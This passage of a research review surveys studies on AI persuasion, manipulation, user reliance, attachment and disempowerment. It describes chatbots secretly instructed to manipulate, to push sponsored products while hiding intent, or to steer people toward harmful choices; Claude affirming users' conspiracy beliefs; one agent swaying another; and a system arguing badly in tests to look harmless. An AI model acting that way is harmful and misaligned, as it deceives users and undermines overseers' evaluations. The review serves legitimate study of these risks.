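In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In September 2026, the researchers who had tested the debaters contacted their participants again, mostly about ten months after the conversations on policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect the effect on donations. They had registered their plans for the main experiments in advance but not the plan for this follow-up, so it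 deserves a little less weight.

About a seventh of the AI's effect persisted after one conversation of about 14 minutes. That is strong evidence that participants were not merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. For people who have only one conversation, it is also much less alarming than the original figure. But for officials who consult an adviser every day, each conversation might restore or add to the effect of the last. Nobody has yet shown whether this happens, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for further work.

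### Why counting suspicious messages is not enough

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's influence can be measured by counting signs of manipulation in its messages, such as threats or guilt trips. Experiments on thousands of people are slow and far more expensive than such a count. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India.

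Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to favour one side. For some participants, the instruction was to use particular manipulative techniques. For others, it was to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone or inventing facts. The control group read a set of cards that favoured the same side. The results therefore compare the conversation with one-sided reading and don't measure the conversation's whole effect.

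The researchers also tested whether people would act on their opinions. Participants could, for example, sign a petition, or give up part of their bonus to fund a campaign, back their investment strategy or try the supplement. The campaigns and products were not real, as the researchers explained afterwards.

In the policy conversations, an automated judge checked the model's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, attacks on other groups, false promises and invented urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate people, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, signed the petition or gave money.

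The other results were mixed. When instructed to manipulate, the model was better at strengthening people's existing views about investments and at reversing their views about supplements. In the health studies, the model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening views. India's results differed from those of the other two countries on most measures. Testing an AI financial adviser in Britain would therefore reveal little about an AI health adviser in India.

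Individual cues were not a consistent sign of influence either. In the policy conversations, people changed their opinions less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked other groups. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, so this pattern doesn't show that fear makes people harder to persuade. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

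Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap with different methods. They applied four existing systems for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to 1,035 conversations in which people sought everyday advice. Scores for truthfulness, fairness and the presence of manipulative tactics were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. A general rating of persuasiveness was the only score related to belief change, but the correlation was weak, at 0.14 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none).

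Asking language models directly to predict the change in belief worked better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But the predictions were wrong by about 15 points on average, which is more than the effect of a typical persuasive conversation, so they would be little use for judging how much one official's beliefs had changed.

Flattery has a similar problem as an indicator. For *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. The model was *sycophantic* (it flattered or accommodated people) in nearly every conversation. The sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions. In Oberman's model, though, flattery could build reliance on later advice.

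### Assistants with a hidden incentive

People expect a shopping assistant, unlike a debater, to serve them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far an assistant could exploit that expectation. The researchers asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose one to keep. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored".

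People who chose at random would therefore have ended up with a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. The results for different ways of promoting the books were:

| How participants shopped | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
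| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% |

The sponsored books were chosen at random, which makes this an unusually clean measurement of power. They had no shared appeal that could have drawn people to them, so the gap between 61.2 and 22.4 per cent shows how much the persuasive conversation could change the outcome compared with ordinary paid placement. However, the chatbot could pick any book from the sponsored fifth that suited the person, which is much easier than selling everyone the same unappealing book.

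The chatbot was about 20 points less effective when it hid its intent, but its steering was also harder to notice. In that condition, 14.6 per cent of people reported any bias, compared with 22.3 per cent with the openly persuasive chatbot. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the share who chose sponsored books. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for political conversations, in which some participants read a general warning beforehand. Knowing that a chatbot has a motive may help more in political arguments than in shopping, where people half expect a sales pitch.

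Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied choices that could hurt people. They gave 233 participants imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good solution and three harmful ones. One AI assistant tried to help, another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim and a list of psychological tactics.

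In the emotional scenarios, 42.3 per cent of choices shifted towards a harmful option with the second assistant, compared with 12.8 per cent with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the figure was a little over 60 per cent, compared with 28.3 or 35.8 per cent (the paper's results section and abstract give different figures). The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates. More than three-quarters of participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

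This means that an AI adviser with a hidden preference for motorways might sway a ministry's officials through normal conversation, without special tricks, and the officials could still be satisfied with its advice.

### Does manipulation depend on what is good for people?

Sabour and colleagues could count harmful shifts only because they had decided in advance which options were harmful. That is reasonable when one option is a product that does not exist. Deciding this would be much harder for the motorway, where the officials disagree about what would be best. Measuring the persuasive effect requires no such decision but, like Dahl's M, the measure does not distinguish explaining the evidence from frightening people into agreeing.

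Akbulut and colleagues try to draw the distinction by separating how influence works from what it leads to. On their account, manipulation wrongs a person whether or not it succeeds, because of what it does to their reasoning. Any further harm depends on whether the person ends up believing or doing something against their own interests. Only judging this further harm requires a view of what is good for the person. Shen and colleagues similarly ask first whether the influence is hidden, exploits a weakness or targets someone personally, and only then whether it is wrong. For example, a chatbot that secretly aims to get people to sleep more might manipulate them and still do them good.

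So we can identify manipulation without a theory of the good life, but we still need a standard for good reasoning. Suppose the adviser warns the officials that an old bridge could collapse. A scanner might flag the warning as an appeal to fear, but if it is true, the officials ought to hear it and be worried. Someone has to know the condition of the bridge to classify the warning correctly.

The stream of factual claims that makes AI so persuasive is even harder to classify as either manipulation or rational persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny, and nobody can scrutinise 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. An adviser could persuade the officials by giving them more claims than they can check, even if nobody would call any single message manipulative.

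One partial solution is to tell people what happened and ask whether they stand by their choice. Salvi and colleagues did this by offering participants a dollar in exchange for their book, before and after revealing which books were sponsored. Before the disclosure, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. Afterwards, the share who kept them fell by about 5 percentage points, and most of those who had wanted to keep their book still did. This method relies on the participants' judgement rather than the researchers', but it cannot show whether they would have liked another book more. It would also fail in the cases that concerned Lukes, where the influence has changed the values by which people judge.

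The same division appears in the rules. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. Article 5 of the Act, for instance, bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Google DeepMind measures both the cues and their effects on people. It published earlier results from these experiments in its Gemini 3 Pro report under the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models. OpenAI addresses manipulation or related ideas in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

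A definition based on serious harm is hard to test before a product is released, because no ethical experiment could cause such harm. It also fits poorly with the kind of influence Lazar had in mind, which affects each person only slightly but reaches a great many people.

### Persuasive effect as a measure of power

In all these experiments the researchers supplied the goal. The persuasive effect is therefore goal-independent, meaning that it measures how far the model can move people towards a position someone else has picked.

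To describe that capacity fully, researchers would have to test it in more than one direction. An adviser that can raise average support for the motorway from 45 to 55, or lower it to 35, has a range of 20 points. Another might also raise it to 55 but be unable to lower it, perhaps because the case against the motorway is weak. An experiment that asked both advisers only to argue in favour would score them equally. The politically balanced list of 707 issues reduces this problem for general claims about AI persuasion but does not remove it for a particular adviser and decision.

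The number also says nothing about reach. A chatbot with an effect of 13 points that talks to one person in a hundred moves average opinion in the population by 0.13 points. One with an effect of a single point that talks to half the population moves it by 0.5. Hackenburg and colleagues make a similar point about media in general, where differences in exposure tend to be much larger than differences in persuasiveness. Their participants were also receiving payment for their attention. Outside an experiment, most people would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a stranger about policy, though they might well spend that long with an assistant they already use for work. (AI systems can also sway one another: Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that one agent could get another to approve requests it would otherwise have rejected.)

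Each participant heard one side of the question, whereas a minister hears from lobbyists, colleagues and newspapers. If both sides of a dispute used equally persuasive systems, their effects might largely cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access, whoever builds the systems could favour one side by deciding which positions they will argue for. The power would then lie with the supplier, and measuring either conversation would not reveal it.

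Finally, the persuasive effect does not show whether a model would try to persuade anyone without being told to. The book experiment suggests that the instruction matters a lot. The five models sold sponsored books to 61.2 per cent of people when the researchers asked them to persuade, but had no significant advantage over a search engine when they described the books neutrally. Even the gentler instructions in the Google DeepMind studies gave the model a side to take. An inspector could therefore find a large persuasive effect in a system with no tendency to seek influence. The inspector could also underestimate a system that argued badly in the test to look harmless.

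## Experiments on trust, reliance and attachment

Besides changing their minds about policies or products, people who regularly use an AI system form an opinion of the system itself and habits around using it. People usually call these opinions and habits "trust", but the word covers at least three things.

*Stated trust* is how reliable people say a system is, usually in questionnaire ratings. *Reliance* is how they use its advice, including how often they ask for it and how often they act on it. *Attachment* is wanting the system's company, which researchers look for in reactions such as sadness when the conversations end.

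Trust, reliance and attachment can occur separately. An official in the transport ministry might say she distrusts the AI adviser but still copy its forecast into her report because the report is due at noon. A colleague might love chatting with it but never use its forecasts. Attachment also differs from dependence, because officials can be fond of an adviser they could replace in a day.

### Planting wrong answers

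If an adviser is always right, officials who check every recommendation will follow all of them, and so will officials who check none. A high rate of compliance with an accurate adviser is therefore not evidence of overreliance. The two groups behave differently only when the adviser makes a mistake, so researchers who want to measure overreliance plant mistakes and count how often people follow them.

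Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven short puzzles in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 121 of the 359 participants to work alone and let the other 238 consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

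Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well.

But the second figure overstates the damage, because it leaves out the puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot and includes people who would have given the same tempting wrong answer without help. Accuracy over all the puzzles is a better measure. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give the correct answer and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give the wrong one.

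The faulty advice therefore led people to answer wrongly about 31 per cent of the questions they would otherwise have got right, and the correct advice corrected about 46 per cent of their mistakes. These shares roughly correspond to ε, the share of messages a person follows in Oberman's reliance equation. Overall, access to a chatbot that was wrong half the time slightly improved people's results, to about 51 per cent.

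It also raised their confidence, which they rated at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Those who had faced more faulty puzzles were not significantly less confident. An inspector would therefore probably learn little by asking officials whether their adviser had misled them.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which people use the system as a tool but still think for themselves. Across their three experiments, participants who received wrong advice followed it 73.2 per cent of the time, and Shaw and Nave classified all those cases as surrender. This rate doesn't measure how much thought participants gave the advice, because someone who studied the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would count the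 same as someone who copied the answer without reading it.

### What bonuses and feedback changed

In another of the experiments, 450 people recruited online could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after every puzzle whether they had got it right.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
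|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice, when they consulted the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, when they consulted the chatbot | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy on the puzzle without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People with the bonus and feedback were much more selective about the advice they followed. They also did better without the chatbot, so they had more right answers to lose. Faulty advice lowered their accuracy by 18.7 points compared with the puzzle they solved alone, while the group without a bonus or feedback lost 11.7 points. The difference between the two losses could easily be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle alone. Still, the measured loss was no smaller in the group with the bonus and feedback, even though people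 in it followed wrong advice less often.

The same people received both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. The feedback also gave participants an unusual advantage by exposing the chatbot's mistakes within seconds, whereas officials may have to wait ten years to find out that a traffic forecast was wrong.

In an experiment with 485 participants, limiting people to 30 seconds per puzzle lowered their accuracy but did not clearly change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

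### Two advisers with the same compliance rate

Suppose two ministries each ask their own AI adviser 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a road will be over capacity by 2035. Both ministries follow 90 per cent of the advice, but one adviser is right 95 per cent of the time and the other only 60 per cent. Without advice, officials in both ministries would have been right 70 per cent of the time, both on the questions their adviser gets right and on those it gets wrong. An official who rejects the advice gives the opposite answer.

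| Out of 1,000 questions | Adviser right 95% of the time | Adviser right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed | 900 | 900 |
| Right advice followed | 880 of 950 (93%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 of 50 (40%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Right answers the officials would have given alone | 700 | 700 |
| Right answers gained by following advice | 215 | 120 |
| Right answers lost by following advice | 5 | 240 |
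| Right answers in the end | 910 | 580 |

An inspector could infer some of this from the advisers' accuracy alone. The weaker adviser gives 600 right answers, so a ministry that follows it 900 times must follow wrong advice at least 300 times. The ministry with the stronger adviser can follow wrong advice at most 50 times.

To find out whether the officials notice mistakes, the inspector would have to calculate compliance separately for right and wrong advice. The officials with the stronger adviser follow 93 per cent of its right advice and 40 per cent of its wrong advice. Those with the weaker adviser follow 90 per cent of both, so they are not telling right advice from wrong.

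The inspector also needs to know how the officials would have answered without advice, because following wrong advice is overreliance only if their own judgement would have been better. The weaker adviser leads to 360 wrong answers, but the officials would have got 120 of those wrong anyway. The other 240 are overreliance, and they outnumber the 120 answers the adviser corrects.

An inspector of the stronger adviser would need to know the right answers. Only about 5% of its recommendations are wrong, so the inspector would also need to wait for enough mistakes to appear or plant some.

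Trust that an adviser has earned still gives it power. If the officials with the stronger adviser stopped checking altogether, they would get 950 answers right, 40 more than they do now. Complete deference would be their best policy for as long as the adviser stayed that accurate. Shaw and Nave likewise say that surrender can be a sensible response to a system with better judgement. But, as with Oberman's kind adviser, deference would leave the officials with no defence if the adviser's behaviour changed. An inspector looking for overreliance might therefore find none, even if the adviser could make the ministry do almost anything.

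### Who is most easily swayed

Stated trust does predict reliance. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a three-item questionnaire about trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often. They were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, with odds about 3.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in trust score. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have said they trusted AI because they had just relied on it.

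*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) studied trust over several conversations. In the project, called Talk2AI, 770 Italian adults each talked to one of four language models, chosen at random, once a week for four weeks. Each person discussed the same topic throughout, either climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Before each conversation, participants rated their trust in language models. Afterwards, they rated how strongly they held their original view and how much the conversation had changed it.

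People's convictions stayed fairly stable over the four weeks. Those who reported more change tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to have a higher *need for cognition*, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. A statistical model based on people's backgrounds, personalities and engagement with the conversations explained 34 per cent of the variation in reported change.

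The result for need for cognition is surprising because Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy thinking were harder to mislead. The tasks may explain the difference. Thinking harder about a puzzle can reveal that an answer is wrong, but with climate change it may mean taking the model's arguments more seriously. If so, an inspector could not use one personality test to find the officials most at risk from every kind of advice. Higher trust was associated with more influence in both studies.

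"Only" in the title of the Talk2AI paper is too strong. Carrillo and colleagues asked people how much they had changed, and people can be poor judges of that. The platform also encouraged participants to challenge the model early in each conversation, with ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?" Some people reported more influence than others under those conditions, but that doesn't mean everyone else is immune.

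### Wanting a system more while enjoying it less

People had little chance to form a relationship with the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a friendlier system makes people more attached to it over a month. They adjusted how much a model showed relationship-seeking behavior: joking, expressing emotion, claiming to have had experiences and showing interest in the user.

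The researchers controlled this behaviour with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of the model (Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1) while it processed text. Multiplying the list by a larger number strengthened the behaviour, and a negative number made the model colder and more formal. They used five multipliers from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Written instructions could have produced similar behaviour, but in the researchers' tests a user could often undo them by asking the model to talk differently. The vector was much harder to override.

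The experiment began with 2,028 adults, who matched the British population in age, gender and race. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a setting, a type of topic (personal wellbeing or British politics), and a model that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91 per cent finished. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions roughly a month later.

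After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the cold ones.

Attachment, by contrast, rose. At the end of each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. These ratings averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking versions than with cold ones. They rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster where the model sought a relationship more strongly. Meanwhile, participants came to feel less understood by the model. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which psychologists also study in addiction.

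Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, so it may reflect ordinary sadness at an ending as well as a growing desire for the model. To check the questionnaires against behaviour, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye to the model after the final session. Forty-four per cent did so, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had had only one conversation. But the rate did not differ significantly overall between the relationship-seeking and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

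Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their own ratings changed over the month. They put 23 per cent in a group that wanted the model more while liking it less. Ratings vary by chance, so some people would land in this group even if their feelings had not changed. Comparing the versions of the model is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in the group.

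The *dose-response curve*, which shows how the effect changes with the strength of the behaviour, peaked at +0.5. At +1, people found the model less appealing and became less attached to it than at +0.5. An inspector who tested only the two ends of the scale would underestimate how much attachment a model could produce. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was at about +0.28. On this curve, making such a model somewhat warmer would increase attachment.

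Developers often train models on people's ratings of short, separate conversations. Those ratings would capture the 11-point lead in enjoyment at the start of the month, but not its decline or the growing sadness. By selecting for a good first impression, developers could therefore make a system better at creating attachment without intending to.

People rated the relationship-seeking and cold versions about equally helpful, so attachment did not mean that they found the system more useful. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. Self-reported reliance was slightly higher with those versions, by 2.7 points.

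Kirk and colleagues treat reliance as a sign of attachment. They measure reliance by asking whether people wished they could discuss problems with the model between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice or used its information. People who talked about personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on this measure than those who talked about politics, yet they found the model less helpful. The higher score may partly reflect the topics, since it is easier to act on advice about sleep than on an argument about tax policy. The researchers did not record whether the advice was right, so the study cannot show overreliance.

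### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured "emotional dependence" on a scale from 1 to 5, based on distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, so the scale measures attachment rather than what people would lose without the system.

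Most people showed very little emotional dependence, with an average score of 1.45 after the first week. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day had higher scores at the end, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed the same trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* and found that the rise in emotional dependence was concentrated among the heaviest users, so an average across everyone would have hidden most of the rise.

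The researchers set only a minimum for how long people used the chatbot each day, so they cannot say whether longer use caused attachment or attachment led to longer use. Usage time also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who used either voice were less emotionally dependent than those who typed. But people with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for text. If the voice led people to stay longer, and staying longer made them more dependent, comparing people at equal times would leave out part of the voice's effect.

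Emotional dependence rose more steeply with daily use among people assigned impersonal topics, such as the history of technology, than among those who chose their own. People who reported more trust in the chatbot also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it, though Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end of the study and present the link as a hypothesis. An official who uses an AI adviser heavily for routine work might therefore become attached to it, even if their conversations are never about feelings.

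Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how a month with ChatGPT compares with a month without it. Also, only 981 of the 2,539 participants recruited completed the study. If those who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the remaining group would look more attached than people in general.

### From paid volunteers to a ministry

Participants in these experiments had little reason to worry about bad advice. Even with Shaw and Nave's bonus, a wrong answer cost 20 cents and a lottery entry. An official who could lose her job over a bridge might check the adviser's work much more carefully. Or she might follow the advice because she could blame the adviser if the bridge turned out badly. The puzzle experiments don't show which reaction is more likely.

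Payment also affects the evidence on attachment. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week, and participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial received $100 for finishing. Their daily return to the chatbot is therefore weak evidence that they wanted to talk to it. Outside an experiment, people who enjoy a system can use it for hours and everyone else can stop, so attachment may be stronger among regular users than among volunteers paid to continue.

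Both attachment trials also lasted only four weeks, which is too short to show how a relationship develops over years, or to observe the loss of skill and the protests when models are retired that can follow long use.

All the participants decided alone, whereas a ministry usually has several people review a recommendation. If each official accepts 80 per cent of an adviser's mistakes, and a second official checks every recommendation independently, 64 per cent of the mistakes (0.8 × 0.8) will get past both. If the second official assumes that her colleague has already checked and just signs, the figure stays at 80 per cent. It could rise further if the first official becomes careless because someone else will look at the work later.

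When a rule requires the adviser's cost estimate, the ministry relies on it whatever its officials think of the adviser. An inspector could test this kind of reliance by planting a mistake in one of the estimates and counting how many offices it passes through before someone stops it.

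## What records of real use show about deference and delegated authority

Volunteers in an experiment mostly use an AI system as the researchers planned, while people in everyday life bring it their own problems and decide for themselves whether to act on its answers. The companies that run these systems hold records of what people ask and what they allow the AI to do. These records cover far more people than any experiment, but they have no control group, so nobody can subtract what would have happened without the AI, as Dahl's measure requires.

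Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company helped to study its own product. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, came from outside the company. Anthropic's involvement gave the researchers access to private conversations, which outsiders cannot use to repeat the analysis. The researchers published the instructions they used to classify conversations so that other companies could apply them to their own chatbots.

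### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince the person that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about wildlife. It might also draft a public comment that misstates their view, which they submit because they are short of time.

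A conversation rarely reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leaves a user with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't their own, or actions that conflict with their values. They compare it with a visit to the doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. This creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor serves the patient well.

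They rated each kind of potential on four levels, starting at "none":

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI lets a mistaken statistic pass | The AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms a delusion or gives invented information |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion | The user regularly treats the AI as the judge of right and wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI |
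| Actions | The user asks for input on minor decisions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and the user's vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

This definition does not count deference as disempowerment, and it counts the loss of a skill only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. An official in the transport ministry could follow every recommendation of the AI adviser and still count as fully empowered if her beliefs were accurate and she would endorse the results. The study therefore measures one kind of harm that soft power can cause, but not how much soft power the AI has.

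### How the researchers classified the conversations

The sample consisted of 1,499,397 conversations, chosen at random from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models, not people, read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations that had little to do with disempowerment, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233, or about 7 per cent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these and wrote summaries, which software grouped into common patterns.

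To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating in 74 per cent of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96 per cent. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". However, the researchers had included extra severe cases, which would have exposed such a rater. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the small model wrongly removed about 12 per cent of those that Opus rated as having moderate or severe potential.

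Errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare. Opus labelled about 1,140 conversations, 0.076 per cent of the total, as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it had wrongly applied that label to one in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A test on 50 conversations cannot rule out an error rate that low.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are not precise, and they report one clear classification failure. Among conversations that Opus flagged as showing users treating the AI as an authority, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users acting as the AI's superior and having it address them by titles such as "Master".

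### What they found

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe potential for distorted actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 1 in 300 |
| Visible distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Visible distortion of actions | 0.018% |

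Low rates can still affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, at the same rates about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs, and about 300,000 would involve severely vulnerable users.

The rates also varied widely by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent on health and less than 1 per cent on software development. Software accounted for about 40 per cent of all conversations, so the overall average partly reflects how much Claude was used for coding. If software's share grew, the average would fall even if the rate for each topic stayed the same.

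The last two rows of the table count cases in which the conversation contained evidence that something had gone wrong. In some, users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and then acted on them, for example by ending relationships. In others, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back regretting it. The researchers' summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me". The researchers found no visible distortion of value judgements.

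Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. That is likely, but it assumes that few of the cases they counted were errors. They could check their classifiers for visible distortion against only a handful of confirmed examples.

When beliefs were at risk, Claude tended to agree emphatically with something the user already suspected, such as being the target of organised surveillance, and seldom invented information. The user then built on Claude's agreement and asked for more confirmation, and most of these conversations became more extreme. When actions were at risk, Claude typically wrote complete scripts. In one group of conversations, it wrote out romantic messages in full and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

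As with Dahl's chameleon, agreement alone does not show influence. Two conversations would both count as severe even if one user would have held the same belief just as firmly without Claude and the other had doubts that a friend could have encouraged.

The four amplifying factors were generally associated with higher rates of both potential and visible distortion. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, visible distortion was most closely associated with attachment and treating the AI as an authority. However, the same model made all the ratings from the same text, so a conversation with alarming content might have received high ratings on several scales at once, which would make the associations look stronger than they are.

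### Higher ratings, and a rise during 2025

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations where users' beliefs were visibly distorted. Conversations where users' actions were visibly distorted received a lower share than average, probably because many of those users had noticed the problem and regretted what they did. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore tend to miss users who had come to believe something false.

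The researchers did not know how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, so the ratings do not prove that users prefer disempowering answers. The finding is consistent with Oberman's assumption that people who defer to an adviser approve of it more, but the researchers did not test that assumption because they did not vary how much users deferred.

Developers often train a *preference model* to predict which replies people will like, and then use it to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would favour disempowering replies. They generated 360 conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over a decision or confirm a doubtful claim, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select among them. The share of disempowering selections changed little when the model had more replies to choose from. Training a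 chatbot with this preference model would probably not have made disempowering replies much more common, but it would not have eliminated them.

To look for changes over time, they classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10 per cent. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise took several months, so the release alone cannot explain it.

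People also talked to Claude more about high-risk topics such as relationships, but this cannot fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or the models may have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain about them and personal conversations made up more of the sample. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right. The trend covers only conversations that users chose to rate, so it may not hold for Claude's other conversations.

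### Influence that builds over months

Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately and did not link conversations from the same person. They acknowledge that this could hide cumulative effects, because someone who acts on a distorted belief may end up in a situation that the distortion helped create.

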